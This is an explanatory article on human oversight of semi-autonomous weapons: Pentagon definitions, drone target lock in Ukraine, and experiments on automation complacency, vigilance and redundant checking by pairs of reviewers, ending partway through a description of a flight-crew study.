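# Human oversight of semi-autonomous weapons: shared review and automation complacency

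## What human reviewers of semi-autonomous weapons do

A semi-autonomous weapon is designed to attack, once activated, only targets that a human operator has selected. Homing missiles and many of the attack drones now flying over Ukraine are semi-autonomous. The weapon may find possible targets, mark them on a screen, track them and steer itself to the one the operator picked. In some strikes one person picks the target alone in a few seconds, while others involve a dozen people on different bases watching the same video for hours before anyone fires.

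The safety of human review depends on how carefully the reviewer checks. Suppose a recognition program labels a school bus as a troop carrier. The mistake does no harm if the reviewer looks at the image and refuses, but if they glance at the label, which has been right all week, and approve the attack, the review has added a short delay and no safety. How often reviewers catch such errors depends on their attention and judgment, which psychologists have studied for decades in cockpits, control rooms and the armed forces.

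### Three classes of weapon

Most discussion of semi-autonomous weapons uses terms from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), its definitions also appear in mainstream debates, such as the February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons. International forums, however, have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued in June 2026, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed in early September, apparently without a new public text, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use.

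The Department's definitions depend on who selects the target. "Target selection" means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement, and to engage a target is to use force against it. In a *semi-autonomous weapon system*, the operator selects the targets. Software may acquire, track and identify potential targets, draw the operator's attention to them ("cueing"), prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and guide the weapon in its final approach. An *autonomous weapon system* can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous weapon designed to let an operator step in and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

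The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a group instead of a single target, but it has to be a particular group, such as a specific flight of aircraft or formation of tanks. "Any tank of a certain model" does not count. This clause keeps the semi-autonomous class from also covering the other classes of weapon.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only if its operator acts, while a supervised autonomous weapon goes ahead unless the operator stops it. This is the biggest difference between the two classes for the operator. An operator who stops paying attention to a supervised autonomous weapon therefore allows every attack it starts.

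American policy forbids none of the three. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the "human in the loop" requirement officials often cite does not exist. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and, for most autonomous weapons, a review by senior officials before development and another before fielding. Purely semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these senior reviews, though they still need testing and the ordinary approvals. The exemption makes sense only if the operator's selection of targets is a real check.

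### A missile, a battery and a drone

A fighter pilot locks a heat-seeking missile onto an enemy aircraft and fires. After launch, the missile steers itself and the pilot can turn away, which is why it is called "fire and forget". It is a semi-autonomous weapon because the pilot chose the target. Such weapons existed long before the current interest in AI. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists as one early example the SWOD-9 BAT, a radar-guided anti-ship glide bomb that the US Navy used in combat in 1945 (CNAS, 2021). The AIM-9, a heat-seeking air-to-air missile, followed in 1958.

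A missile that locks on only after launch is harder to classify. When its seeker switches on, it can detect anything within a certain patch of sky or sea, called the "acquisition basket", and it homes on something there. The Department still counts such a missile as semi-autonomous, provided that crews follow tactics and procedures that maximise the chance that the basket holds only the selected targets. The label therefore depends on what crews do as well as on the hardware. It also reflects what the crew intends to hit, and does not stop the missile from homing on an airliner that strays into the basket.

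An air-defence battery with an automatic mode, such as the American Patriot, can switch from one class of weapon to another. In semi-automatic mode, the radar and software track an incoming object, but the battery fires only when an operator orders it to, which makes it semi-autonomous. In automatic mode, it fires at what its software has classified as a threat unless an operator stops it, which makes it operator-supervised autonomous. The argument for automatic mode is speed. The directive waives senior review for supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or an occupied base against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack uses more missiles than the defenders can handle one by one. The waiver covers only weapons that fire at materiel. The same people may work at the same screens in both modes, but switching to automatic changes their job from ordering shots to being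 ready to stop them within seconds.

Russian jamming often cuts the link between a Ukrainian drone and its operator shortly before impact. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th Unmanned Systems Regiment, described the usual remedy to Business Insider in August 2026, in an interview relayed in Spanish in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo cuando Rusia*. The operator identifies a target on the video, selects it and marks it for the guidance software, which then tracks the mark. Zhluktenko calls this function "target lock". If jamming disables the satellite navigation, video or command link during the final approach, the drone continues to the marked target on its own.

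Terminal guidance is useful even without jamming. The Hornet, a strike drone from Perennial Autonomy, connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can break the connection. The Ukrainian LITAVR drone also has terminal guidance built in, and the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law sells a guidance module, the TFL-1, that fits several models of drone.

By the directive's test, this drone is a semi-autonomous weapon, a cheap relative of the fire-and-forget missile. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), since superseded, required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that lost its link not select and engage anything an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone that lost its link and completed its run on the marked truck would have complied. The matching paragraph of the 2023 text instead requires that the weapon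 have no mode in which its makers intend it to function autonomously.

Target lock changes when a human can review the decision. The review has to happen before the operator marks the target, or in the seconds between the mark and the loss of signal. Once the link is lost, nobody can reverse the decision, even if a marked truck turns out to be an ambulance or the tracker slips onto the car beside it.

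Other uses are closer to the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. *Without GPS and constant communication*, a September 2026 report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, quotes an expert who describes an operator guiding a drone to the area of the target, where the drone begins to search for and identify the target on its own. If the operator chose one particular rocket launcher and the drone only has to find it again, the weapon is still semi-autonomous. If the drone instead compares its camera image with stored pictures of fuel trucks and attacks whichever truck matches, the weapon is autonomous, because the operator chose only a type of object and a place, and the weapon selected the target.

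Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack of June 2025 on Russian air bases with drones smuggled close by truck, is hard to classify for the same reason. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* relays Ukraine's account that some drones that lost their signal followed pre-planned routes with the help of AI, and that their warheads activated automatically on detecting targets. Whether those drones were semi-autonomous depends on whether someone had selected the particular target aircraft beforehand, which is unclear from that account.

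Zhluktenko says that every system now on the battlefield keeps a human in the loop to a large extent. But UNIAN also reports that Ukraine wants more autonomy because its army is smaller than Russia's. It hopes to reduce the number of decisions each operator makes and perhaps let one person run many drones at once. That person would have less time to look at each target.

### Software that only recommends

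A *decision-support system* is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets and leaves the decision to a person. For example, a program might analyze a day of surveillance video and give an analyst a list of forty buildings, each with a score. Such software neither carries nor releases a warhead, so on the ordinary reading it falls outside Directive 3000.09, which covers only weapon systems.

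That line has critics. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, argues for treating the whole "kill chain" as a weapon system, including the software that fuses sensor data and selects what to strike. This has some merit, since a wrong entry on a target list can kill the same people as a missile seeker that locks onto the wrong target. But it would be hard to keep map software and databases out of a definition that covered every program feeding a targeting decision, and test rules written for missiles would fit those badly.

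The outcome of this dispute changes little for the reviewer. An analyst with a list of buildings and a drone operator with a box drawn round a truck must both judge from other evidence whether a machine has proposed the right target. The analyst may have more time, and more people may look at the building before a strike.

The definitions set no minimum for how closely an operator must look at a target before "selecting" it. Vasyl Martyshchenko (2026), in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a piece for Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service, quotes an enthusiastic description of software that picks up a target from a kilometre away and puts a square on it when the person may not even see it. The directive allows this kind of cueing in a semi-autonomous weapon as long as the operator keeps control of the decision to select. Under the definitions, the operator has selected the target whether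 they study the square for a minute or accept it at once.

The Pentagon says its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. It was responding to a June 2026 Bloomberg report, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, about a revision of American targeting doctrine approved in April. The revised text describes current practice as one in which a human initiates actions, and it envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If that monitoring amounts to a veto, attacks that now require a human's approval would go ahead unless a human stopped them.

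Reviewers also may not know how often their software errs. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously once it was in service, which may be partly because some of the projects were at an early stage. Without a running count of errors, an analyst has only personal experience to help decide how carefully to check the software's output.

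### One strike, from camera to missile

This simplified example describes an American drone strike in support of ground troops. The posts involved are typical, but they vary between operations.

| Person | Place | What reaches them | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor operator | Control station, beside the pilot | Live video | Aims the camera and keeps the laser on the target |
| Pilot | Control station | Live video | Flies the aircraft and releases the missile |
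| Image analysts, or "screeners" | Another base | Live video and replays | Interpret the picture and type findings into a chat |
| Intelligence coordinator | With the crew or near it | Video and chat | Passes information between analysts and crew |
| Commander | With the troops or in an operations centre | Video, or only other people's descriptions | Approves or refuses the strike, often with a lawyer's advice |
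| Air controller | Usually near the commander | Radio, sometimes video | Gives the pilot clearance to fire |

A pickup truck stops two kilometres from a patrol. The sensor operator zooms in. The analysts write that they see four adult men and a possible weapon, and the coordinator reads this out to the crew. The controller passes the report on to the commander, who has to decide whether the men are a threat and whether anyone else is close enough to be hurt. The commander approves the strike, the controller clears the pilot, the pilot fires, and the sensor operator holds the laser on the truck until the missile arrives.

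At each handover, someone describes an image in words or shortens an earlier description, so "possible weapon" can become "weapon". The commander who approves may never have seen the truck. The pilot has seen it but may assume that the analysts, who have replays and bigger screens, know better what was in it. Software could choose where the camera looks, label the men or rank this truck above others, and its output would then pass through the same handovers.

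The missile in this example is not semi-autonomous under the directive, which excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, including laser-guided ones. But people review its use in much the same way as they review the use of semi-autonomous weapons, and military investigations have documented that review in detail.

In *distributed review*, several people check the same target or video, often from different places and in different roles, as with the truck. *Human redundancy* is narrower and means assigning two or more people to the same check so that one can catch what another misses. For example, two analysts might each go through the footage for children. Having six people involved in a strike does not provide six checks, because the pilot and the controller both handle the clearance, but neither is assigned to recount the passengers.

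### How checking goes wrong

*Automation complacency* is checking an automated system less than its actual error rate warrants, usually because it has been reliable. For example, an analyst may stop opening the video behind each entry on a target list after the list has been right for a month. The definition includes the error rate because skimming the output of a system that almost never fails may be a sensible use of time.

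*Automation bias* is giving a machine's output more weight than the other evidence justifies. Here the analyst opens the video and sees men carrying what look like farm tools, but still accepts the label "armed". People often confuse automation bias with complacency, which concerns how much of the evidence a person examines rather than how they interpret it. Both analysts approve the same wrong target, so the outcome does not distinguish the two problems, but a log of the files each analyst opened might. A rule that nobody may approve a target without playing the video could reduce complacency, but it would not help the biased analyst, who had already played it.

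Either failing can lead to two kinds of error. An *omission error* is failing to act on a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as when the software does not flag a clinic next to the target and the analyst does not look for one. A *commission error* is acting on a wrong recommendation from the machine, as when the software marks a clinic as a barracks and the analyst approves it as a target.

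People can also trust a machine too little. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting reliable machine advice. For example, an analyst who remembers one of a program's mistakes may keep overruling it, even though it is right more often than she is. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't prove that people are reviewing well.

*Vigilance decrement* is the fall in detection of rare signals as time on watch grows. For example, a sensor operator in the fifth hour of watching a quiet compound might miss a child at a doorway whom he would have noticed in the first ten minutes. This can happen without automation, if the watch is long and dull. Complacency can also make a reviewer miss something unusual on a screen, but it comes from trusting the machine, and a well-rested reviewer can start a shift already complacent from the week before. Relieving the operator every hour ought to help with the decrement,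 but it would do little about complacency if the replacement trusts the machine just as much.

The remaining two arise only in groups. *Diffusion of responsibility* is each person feeling less responsible because others are present who could act. For example, an analyst notices that one of the figures by a truck looks rather small but doesn't report it, because she assumes the commander's staff are watching too. *Social loafing* is putting less effort into a task when the result is shared with others. Two analysts with a joint list to clear may each check it less carefully than they would a list of their own. Giving one named person the duty to call a halt addresses the first problem, where someone sees a reason to stop but stays silent. Analysts who are loafing may never find that reason, so it would make more sense to record each analyst's findings separately, which keeps individual effort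 visible.

*Meaningful human control*, a phrase from the debate over regulation, is the demand that people have enough information, time and power over a weapon to be responsible for what it does. An operator who is given a label but no picture, and has three seconds to decide, does not have meaningful control.

### Whether checks catch errors, and whether more checkers catch more

The first measure of a human check is the share of the machine's errors it stops. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to that share. If a program proposes 100 targets and 5 are wrong, a reviewer who approves all of them is right 95% of the time but catches no errors. This reviewer's accuracy would rise if the program became more reliable.

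The second is what happens to that share when more people check. On paper the gain is large. If one reviewer misses 20 percent of the wrong targets, and another also misses 20 percent, independently, then both will miss the same one in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of cases. (These figures are invented, to show the arithmetic.)

Two people who watch the same video are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Suppose a single reviewer misses 20 percent of wrong targets, and half of those misses involve something no viewer could have seen, such as a family inside a closed vehicle. Adding reviewers would not catch that 10 percent. Each reviewer misses one in nine of the other 90 percent, so if those misses are independent, both reviewers miss one in 81 of them. The pair therefore misses about 11 percent of all wrong targets, compared with 4 percent if all their misses were independent.

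The calculation also assumes that people check as carefully with a partner as they do alone. If a reviewer working alone misses a fraction *m* of the errors, an independent pair does better only if each member's miss rate stays below the square root of *m*. For *m* = 0.2, that limit is about 0.45. If diffusion of responsibility or loafing raises both reviewers' miss rates to that limit, the pair misses 20 percent of the errors, the same as one attentive reviewer working alone.

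More reviewers can also block more justified attacks. If either of two reviewers can veto a target, and each independently rejects 10 percent of correct targets, the pair rejects 19 percent.

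## Experiments on one person monitoring reliable automation

Psychologists usually measure how often people miss automation failures by giving one person a simulated cockpit or control room, automating part of the work and having the automation fail occasionally. The people in the experiments below were in much the same position as a target analyst working alone, since they had a machine that was often right and, in most cases, other work to do. None of the experiments involved a live weapon.

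### The 1993 flight simulation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the classic experiments on complacency. Forty people ran a simple flight simulation on a PC in four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment they had three jobs at once, steering and managing the fuel by hand while software watched the gauges for them.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the set-up in more detail. It reports on 24 adults and appears to cover the same experiment. For the steering task, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting symbol in the middle of a window. For the fuel task, they switched pumps on and off to keep two tanks at a set level. The third window showed four gauges whose pointers wobbled around the centre of the scale. Sixteen times every ten minutes, one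 pointer began to wobble around a different point, which counted as a malfunction.

When the software detected a fault, as it usually did, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. If the software missed a fault, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to spot the displaced pointer and press a key. If the participant missed it too, the pointer went back to normal ten seconds after the fault began.

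The researchers told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated. They also warned that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

For some participants, the software's reliability stayed constant. It caught either 14 of the 16 faults in each ten-minute block (87.5 percent), leaving two for the participant to find, or 9 (56.25 percent), leaving seven. For the other participants, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

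In the first block, the two groups did not differ significantly. In each of the remaining 11 blocks, the group with variable software caught significantly more of the faults that the software missed. Its detection rate passed 80 percent after the fourth block, while the constant-software group's rate stayed low. A difference in skill doesn't explain the gap, because both groups had detected faults at similar, high rates when they watched the gauges without automation.

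For the last 20 minutes, the researchers shut off the gauge software, so participants had to find all 16 faults in each block themselves. Those who had worked with software of constant reliability improved, but they still found fewer faults than the others.

Surprisingly, the level of reliability made no significant difference within the constant group. People whose software missed seven faults in every block did about as badly as people whose software missed two. Each subgroup had only about six people, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Still, people stopped watching the gauges closely even when the software missed nearly half of all faults. The explanation given in the 1992 report is what the psychologist Ellen Langer calls "premature cognitive commitment". People form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and every later encounter that goes the same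 way reinforces that view. On this account, people don't settle on a fixed view of software whose performance keeps changing.

In a second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues removed the steering and fuel tasks. With only the gauges to watch, people detected the software's failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether its reliability was constant or variable. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people had missed them earlier because they were looking at the other tasks.

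### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both.

An analyst has to check a list of targets proposed by a machine, answer a radio and finish a report. On Monday she opens the video behind every entry, and every video matches its label. Each match makes the next video seem less worth opening, while the radio and the report still need immediate attention. By Wednesday she opens only the videos for entries with low scores. Nothing goes wrong, as far as she can tell, so she spends even less time on the list. On Friday a high-scoring entry is a family's house, and she doesn't open the video, which shows children in the yard.

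Cymek, Jahn and Manzey call this process "learned carelessness" in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. It depends on what the person can see. In the flight simulation, a missed fault looked the same as no fault, because the green light stayed on and the pointer soon returned to the centre. Someone who had stopped looking at the gauges got no sign that they should start again. An analyst who approves a wrong target may also not learn of the mistake unless somebody investigates the strike.

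Attention can also explain automation bias. An analyst who plays the video but still accepts the label "armed" may have spent those few seconds looking at the long object in a man's hands rather than at the field he is walking through.

According to the review, automation complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Military experience alone is therefore unlikely to protect a reviewer from either.

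People don't always grow careless, though. Cymek and colleagues also had people check an automated chemical process alone for 48 minutes. The participants checked slightly more often over time, even though the automation never failed. Trust can also fall quickly. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, varied how long people worked with a diagnostic aid before it failed, and whether that failure was their first or second. Failures affected people more strongly than good experiences did. One bad label may lead an analyst to go back to opening every video, if she discovers the error.

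Alberdi (2009) doubts that complacency explains many of these errors, and argues that they often come from complicated decisions under uncertainty. On this view, how people use a computer's help depends on the particular case, their own skill and the design of the machine. An analyst who studies a blurred image for five minutes, remains unsure and accepts the software's wrong label has made a commission error, but it would be odd to call her complacent. The objection is weaker for the flight simulation, where people easily detected the same faults when they had nothing else to do.

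### How better software can make errors harder to catch

Suppose a program gets 10 of every 100 targets wrong and a careful analyst catches eight of the errors, so two get through. An improved version gets only four wrong. If the analyst now trusts it so much that she catches just one of the four, three get through. The software has improved and the outcome is worse. (The numbers are invented.)

A software upgrade lets more errors through when the reviewer's miss rate grows by a larger factor than the software's error rate shrinks. Here the error rate fell by a factor of 2.5, from 10 percent to 4, while the miss rate rose by a factor of 3.75, from 20 percent to 75. If the software improves further and gets only one target in 100 wrong, at most one error per 100 targets gets through, even if the reviewer checks nothing. Total errors are then lower, but the human check is also worth less, and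 anyone who still relies on it as a safeguard is mistaken.

The two constant levels of reliability in the 1993 experiments produced similar results, so the experiments do not prove that people miss a larger share of errors as software improves. Both levels were poor by the standards of working equipment. Even at 87.5 percent reliability, a participant had a fault to find every five minutes on average. In their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that complacency could limit performance after a total failure even with automation that is 99 to 100 percent reliable, but they did not test such automation.

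Rare errors are likely to be harder to catch. A reviewer who handles 50 targets a day from a program that errs once in 1,000 will meet one error every 20 working days on average, so she has few chances to learn what an error looks like. The errors that remain may also be subtler, since engineers tend to fix the obvious ones first.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in 1983 as an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the more its operator loses the skills and the grasp of the situation needed to step in when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply her argument to AI agents, programs that carry out many steps by themselves but ask a user to approve some. They describe "approval fatigue", in which people who keep approving requests stop looking closely at what they approve. They also warn that long-term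 users lose the critical skills needed to oversee these systems. Their paper is a position paper rather than an experiment, and it deals with civilian systems such as coding tools, but approving an agent's next step is similar to an analyst's job of approving a machine's next target.

### When skipping a check is sensible

Suppose a program mislabels one photograph in 1,000, each mistake takes an hour to correct later, and a one-minute check always finds the mistake. Checking all 1,000 photographs would take nearly 17 hours and save one hour of correction, so a person who skips those checks should not be called complacent.

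More generally, a check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the machine is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check reveals it, *L* is the loss if the error stands and *c* is the cost of the check. A more reliable machine has a smaller *p*, so the best rate of checking falls as the machine improves. Complacency means checking less than this best rate.

For a planned strike on a building, *L* may be the lives of a family. If the program errs once in 1,000 and a one-minute check always finds the error, preventing one wrong strike takes the same 17 hours of work, which is little compared with those lives. For an air-defence crew with missiles seconds away, spending a minute on one track could get everyone on the base killed. A rate of checking that is recklessly low for the planned strike can therefore be too high for the air-defence crew. The analyst saves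 a minute by skipping a check, but the people in the building bear the risk, so her convenience is a poor guide to the best rate.

In the flight simulation, people with constant software probably checked the gauges less than they should have. Those with variable software caught far more faults and did no worse at steering or fuel management, so checking more seems to have barely affected their other tasks. Also, if people had matched their checking to the error rate, those with seven faults to find in each block should have watched more closely than those with two, yet they did not detect a significantly larger share. This second point is weaker because the subgroups were so small. Light checking may still have been sensible here too. The 1992 report gives no best rate of checking, and the researchers had told people to focus on steering and fuel, so those with constant software may have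 been following instructions.

An analyst who has stopped opening the videos can no longer estimate from her own work how often the software is wrong, so she cannot tell how often it would be best to open them.

### Four hours with four drones

The people in the flight simulation were busy, but many drone crews have too little to do. According to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, shifts on the Predator, an armed American drone, could last up to 12 hours, and operators spent most of that time watching and waiting.

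Researchers disagree about why attention fades on such watches, and *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) describes two views. The psychologist Peter Hancock blames the displays typical of laboratory experiments, which bore people and take away their sense of control. Real equipment may not share these features. Joel Warm and his colleagues argue that automation makes a vigilance decrement more likely however good the display is, because it turns an active controller into a monitor. Warm's group found such a decrement in a simulated drone mission.

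Mary Cummings and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) simulated a quiet four-hour shift in which one person supervised several unmanned vehicles (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013, *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*). *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment, with usable data from 30 people aged 19 to 32, 43 percent of whom had military experience.

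Each operator supervised four vehicles that searched a map for targets. Software planned the routes and scheduled the tracking. The operator told the software where to search, identified each target it found, approved missile launches against hostile ones, and reviewed a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. The researchers made the work slow on purpose. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map, and only one new target became available each hour.

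Three people at a time sat in a mock control room, each running a separate mission. They had snacks, magazines, their phones and a second screen with internet access. The researchers filmed them and later sorted every moment into one of three states:

| State | What the person was doing | Average share of the four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Directed attention | Only watching or using the simulation | 34% |
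| Divided attention | Watching the screen while eating, stretching or chatting | 22% |
| Distracted | Not attending to the simulation at all | 44% |

Time spent distracted ranged from 7 percent for one person to 79 percent for another. People spent most of that time on phones, books, email and homework, and their directed attention fell as the hours passed.

The mission required about 1.9 percent of each person's time, or four and a half minutes out of four hours, but people spent an average of 11.4 percent, about 27 minutes, working with the simulation. They redrew plans and added searches that nobody had asked for. This extra activity was associated with finding and destroying targets faster but tracking them worse, because it interrupted software that tracked better when left alone. Giving an idle operator something to do can therefore harm performance.

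Mastracchio and colleagues found that four of the five best performers spent more than a third of the session distracted. The person in second place scored only 1 percent below the winner by periodically switching his attention back to the screen, just often enough to help the automation when necessary. The experiment can't support MIT News's claim that operators performed better with a little distraction, because the researchers did not assign some people to be distracted and others not. The best performer also paid the most attention, and across all 30 people more directed attention was associated with better scores, though the correlation fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

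The 44 percent figure is not an estimate for a real control station, where operators may have fewer distractions and more at stake. The experiment also did not measure how many wrong targets people approved. MIT News reports that participants told hostile from friendly targets by a colour code, which is far easier than deciding whether a man on a grainy video is carrying a rifle or a shovel. Switching attention back and forth worked in a simulation that prompted people when a decision was needed, but it would work less well for events that come without a prompt, such as a child appearing in a doorway for three seconds.

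### Remedies for a lone monitor

One remedy is to let people see the automation fail during training. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people on a simulated industrial process with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some of them experienced faults for which the system raised no alarm. The researchers told the others only that failures might occur. Those who had experienced these faults later checked for unannounced faults more carefully and made fewer omission errors. But they trusted the system's diagnoses as much as the others did and made just as many commission errors.

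People apparently learned to watch only for the kind of failure they had seen. An analyst who, in training, has seen software overlook a clinic might start to look for unmarked clinics but could still accept a clinic that the software has labelled a barracks. Her training should include wrong labels as well as missing ones. Even that may not be enough, because the 2010 review concluded that training does not prevent automation bias.

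The 1993 result suggests planting errors during real work. If an analyst knows that some entries on her list are fakes, and that their number changes from day to day, she has a reason to keep opening the videos. Her supervisors would also learn what share of the fakes she catches. To use this method safely, they would need a dependable way to remove the fakes before a strike.

A better-established remedy is to hand the task back to the person from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* lists the benefit of intermittent manual control among the field's benchmark findings and reproduces it in a computer model of human performance. Handing tasks back also seems to do little harm in the short run. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people alternated between ten-minute blocks with and without automation, and their performance did not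 suffer significantly when they returned to manual control. A target analyst could spend part of each shift searching raw video without the software's labels. She would get through fewer targets, but she would stay in practice and have her own judgments to compare with the software's.

In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues (2012) had each participant supervise simulated vehicles for four hours with alerts that called them back to the screen and four hours without. The alerts seemed useful for people who were distracted for much of the time, but may not suit people who can keep their attention on the task. Selecting people who can do this is also difficult. Conscientiousness was common among the top performers in the MIT experiment, but Cummings told MIT News that conscientious people may also hesitate when the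 time comes to fire. Some hesitation may be welcome in a reviewer, though.

The effect of holding people accountable for accuracy is harder to judge. The MIT researchers offered a $250 gift card for the best performance, and Hart credits the prize with keeping people more attentive than expected. But everyone was competing for it, so the experiment cannot show how people would have behaved without it. The effect also depends on what a supervisor counts. An analyst judged on how many targets she clears has a reason to skip the videos, and one judged only on wrong approvals can protect herself by refusing everything. Accountability for accuracy has to cover both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, and someone has to find out afterwards which decisions were wrong.

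The simplest way to improve checking may be to take away the checker's other work, since doing so made detection efficient in 1993. However, those sessions lasted only half an hour, and in the MIT experiment attention drifted when people had almost nothing to do for four hours. A reviewer who only checks targets would probably work best in short sessions with plenty to examine.

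## Experiments on two people checking the same automation

Another common remedy for careless checking is to add a second checker. Two radiologists may read the same mammogram, two nurses may work out the same dose, and two analysts could go through the same list of targets. Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin ran most of the relevant experiments. They gave people a simulated industrial job and told some of them that a partner was making the same checks.

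### Alone or with a partner in a chemical plant

In the 2016 experiment by Cymek and colleagues, 36 people, nearly all students, each ran part of a simulated chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order supplies, opened and closed valves to change the coolant, and watched an automated system that controlled a series of reaction chambers. For each chamber, the system displayed a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it was about to take. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on two readings to see the raw data. If they did nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared. Each person had 144 chances to check a diagnosis in 48 minutes.

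Half of the participants worked alone. The researchers told the other half that the person at the next workstation was checking the same chambers, and that only the pair's joint result would count. Partners could not talk or see each other's screens. The automation never failed, so the researchers counted checks rather than errors caught. They credited a pair with a full check if at least one partner had opened both readings.

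| Who checked | Average full checks, out of 144 | Share of chambers |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.28 | 78% |
| One person who believed they had a partner | 84.56 | 59% |
| Both members of a pair together | 125.00 | 87% |

People with a partner made about a quarter fewer checks than people working alone (p = .03). As the researchers intended, they felt less solely responsible for the monitoring, but they did not report significantly less motivation. A supervisor who asked how hard they were trying might therefore have missed the problem.

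The gap in checking widened during the session, as people working alone checked slightly more often over time and people with partners checked slightly less. Pairs outperformed individuals in the first eight minutes but had almost no advantage after that.

### Why the experiment cannot show that pairs and individuals are equal

Over the whole session, pairs made about 13 more checks than people working alone, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .18). If pairs and individuals checked equally often, a difference at least this large would still appear by chance in about 18 percent of such experiments. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, so the result does not show that they checked equally often.

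The published test implies a 95 percent confidence interval from 6 fewer checks by pairs than by people working alone to 31 more. This is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. People working alone left about 32 chambers unchecked, so the results are compatible with a second checker adding no checks or adding almost all the missing ones.

The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the researchers seem to have counted each pair's score twice. The published test has the degrees of freedom for 36 separate scores, but 18 individuals and 9 pairs supply only 27. The study would have needed roughly 500 people to narrow the interval to five checks either way.

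A small gain is also to be expected. If each partner independently checks 59 percent of the chambers, together they will cover 83 percent (1 − 0.41²). The pairs covered 87 percent, but would have covered 95 percent if each partner had checked as often as people working alone. The second person probably did add something in this experiment, but less than if both had kept up that rate.

### When people expect feedback on their own work

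Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments, in which the automation did fail. Again, some people worked alone and others with a partner. Some of those with partners believed only the team's performance mattered, while others expected feedback on their own performance after the experiment.

Participants who expected only a team result made significantly fewer checks than people working alone and found 25 percent fewer of the automation's failures. As a pair, they did no better than one person working alone. Participants who expected individual feedback made about as many checks as people working alone and found about as many failures, so as a pair they did better than one person.

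If both checkers are good, losing a quarter of each one's detections cancels the benefit of having two. Someone who catches 90 percent of failures alone would drop to 67.5 percent, and two such people working independently would catch 1 − 0.325² = 89 percent between them. The same loss matters less when people are poor at the task. Someone who catches 40 percent alone would drop to 30 percent, but two such people would still catch 51 percent between them.

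Individual feedback looks like an easy remedy. Participants were due to receive it only after the experiment, so expecting it was enough to change how they worked. A unit that records each analyst's findings separately could get a similar effect by later checking them against what was really there. Analysts would probably stop expecting feedback, though, if they never received any.

Professional pilots may respond less to this kind of pressure. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and made some of them accountable for their performance. Making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Telling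 an analyst that someone will review her work may achieve little if she already takes responsibility for it or doesn't believe the review will happen.

### Crews in a flight simulator

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared one-person and two-person crews in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment, in which 144 students worked in 48 one-person and 48 two-person crews.

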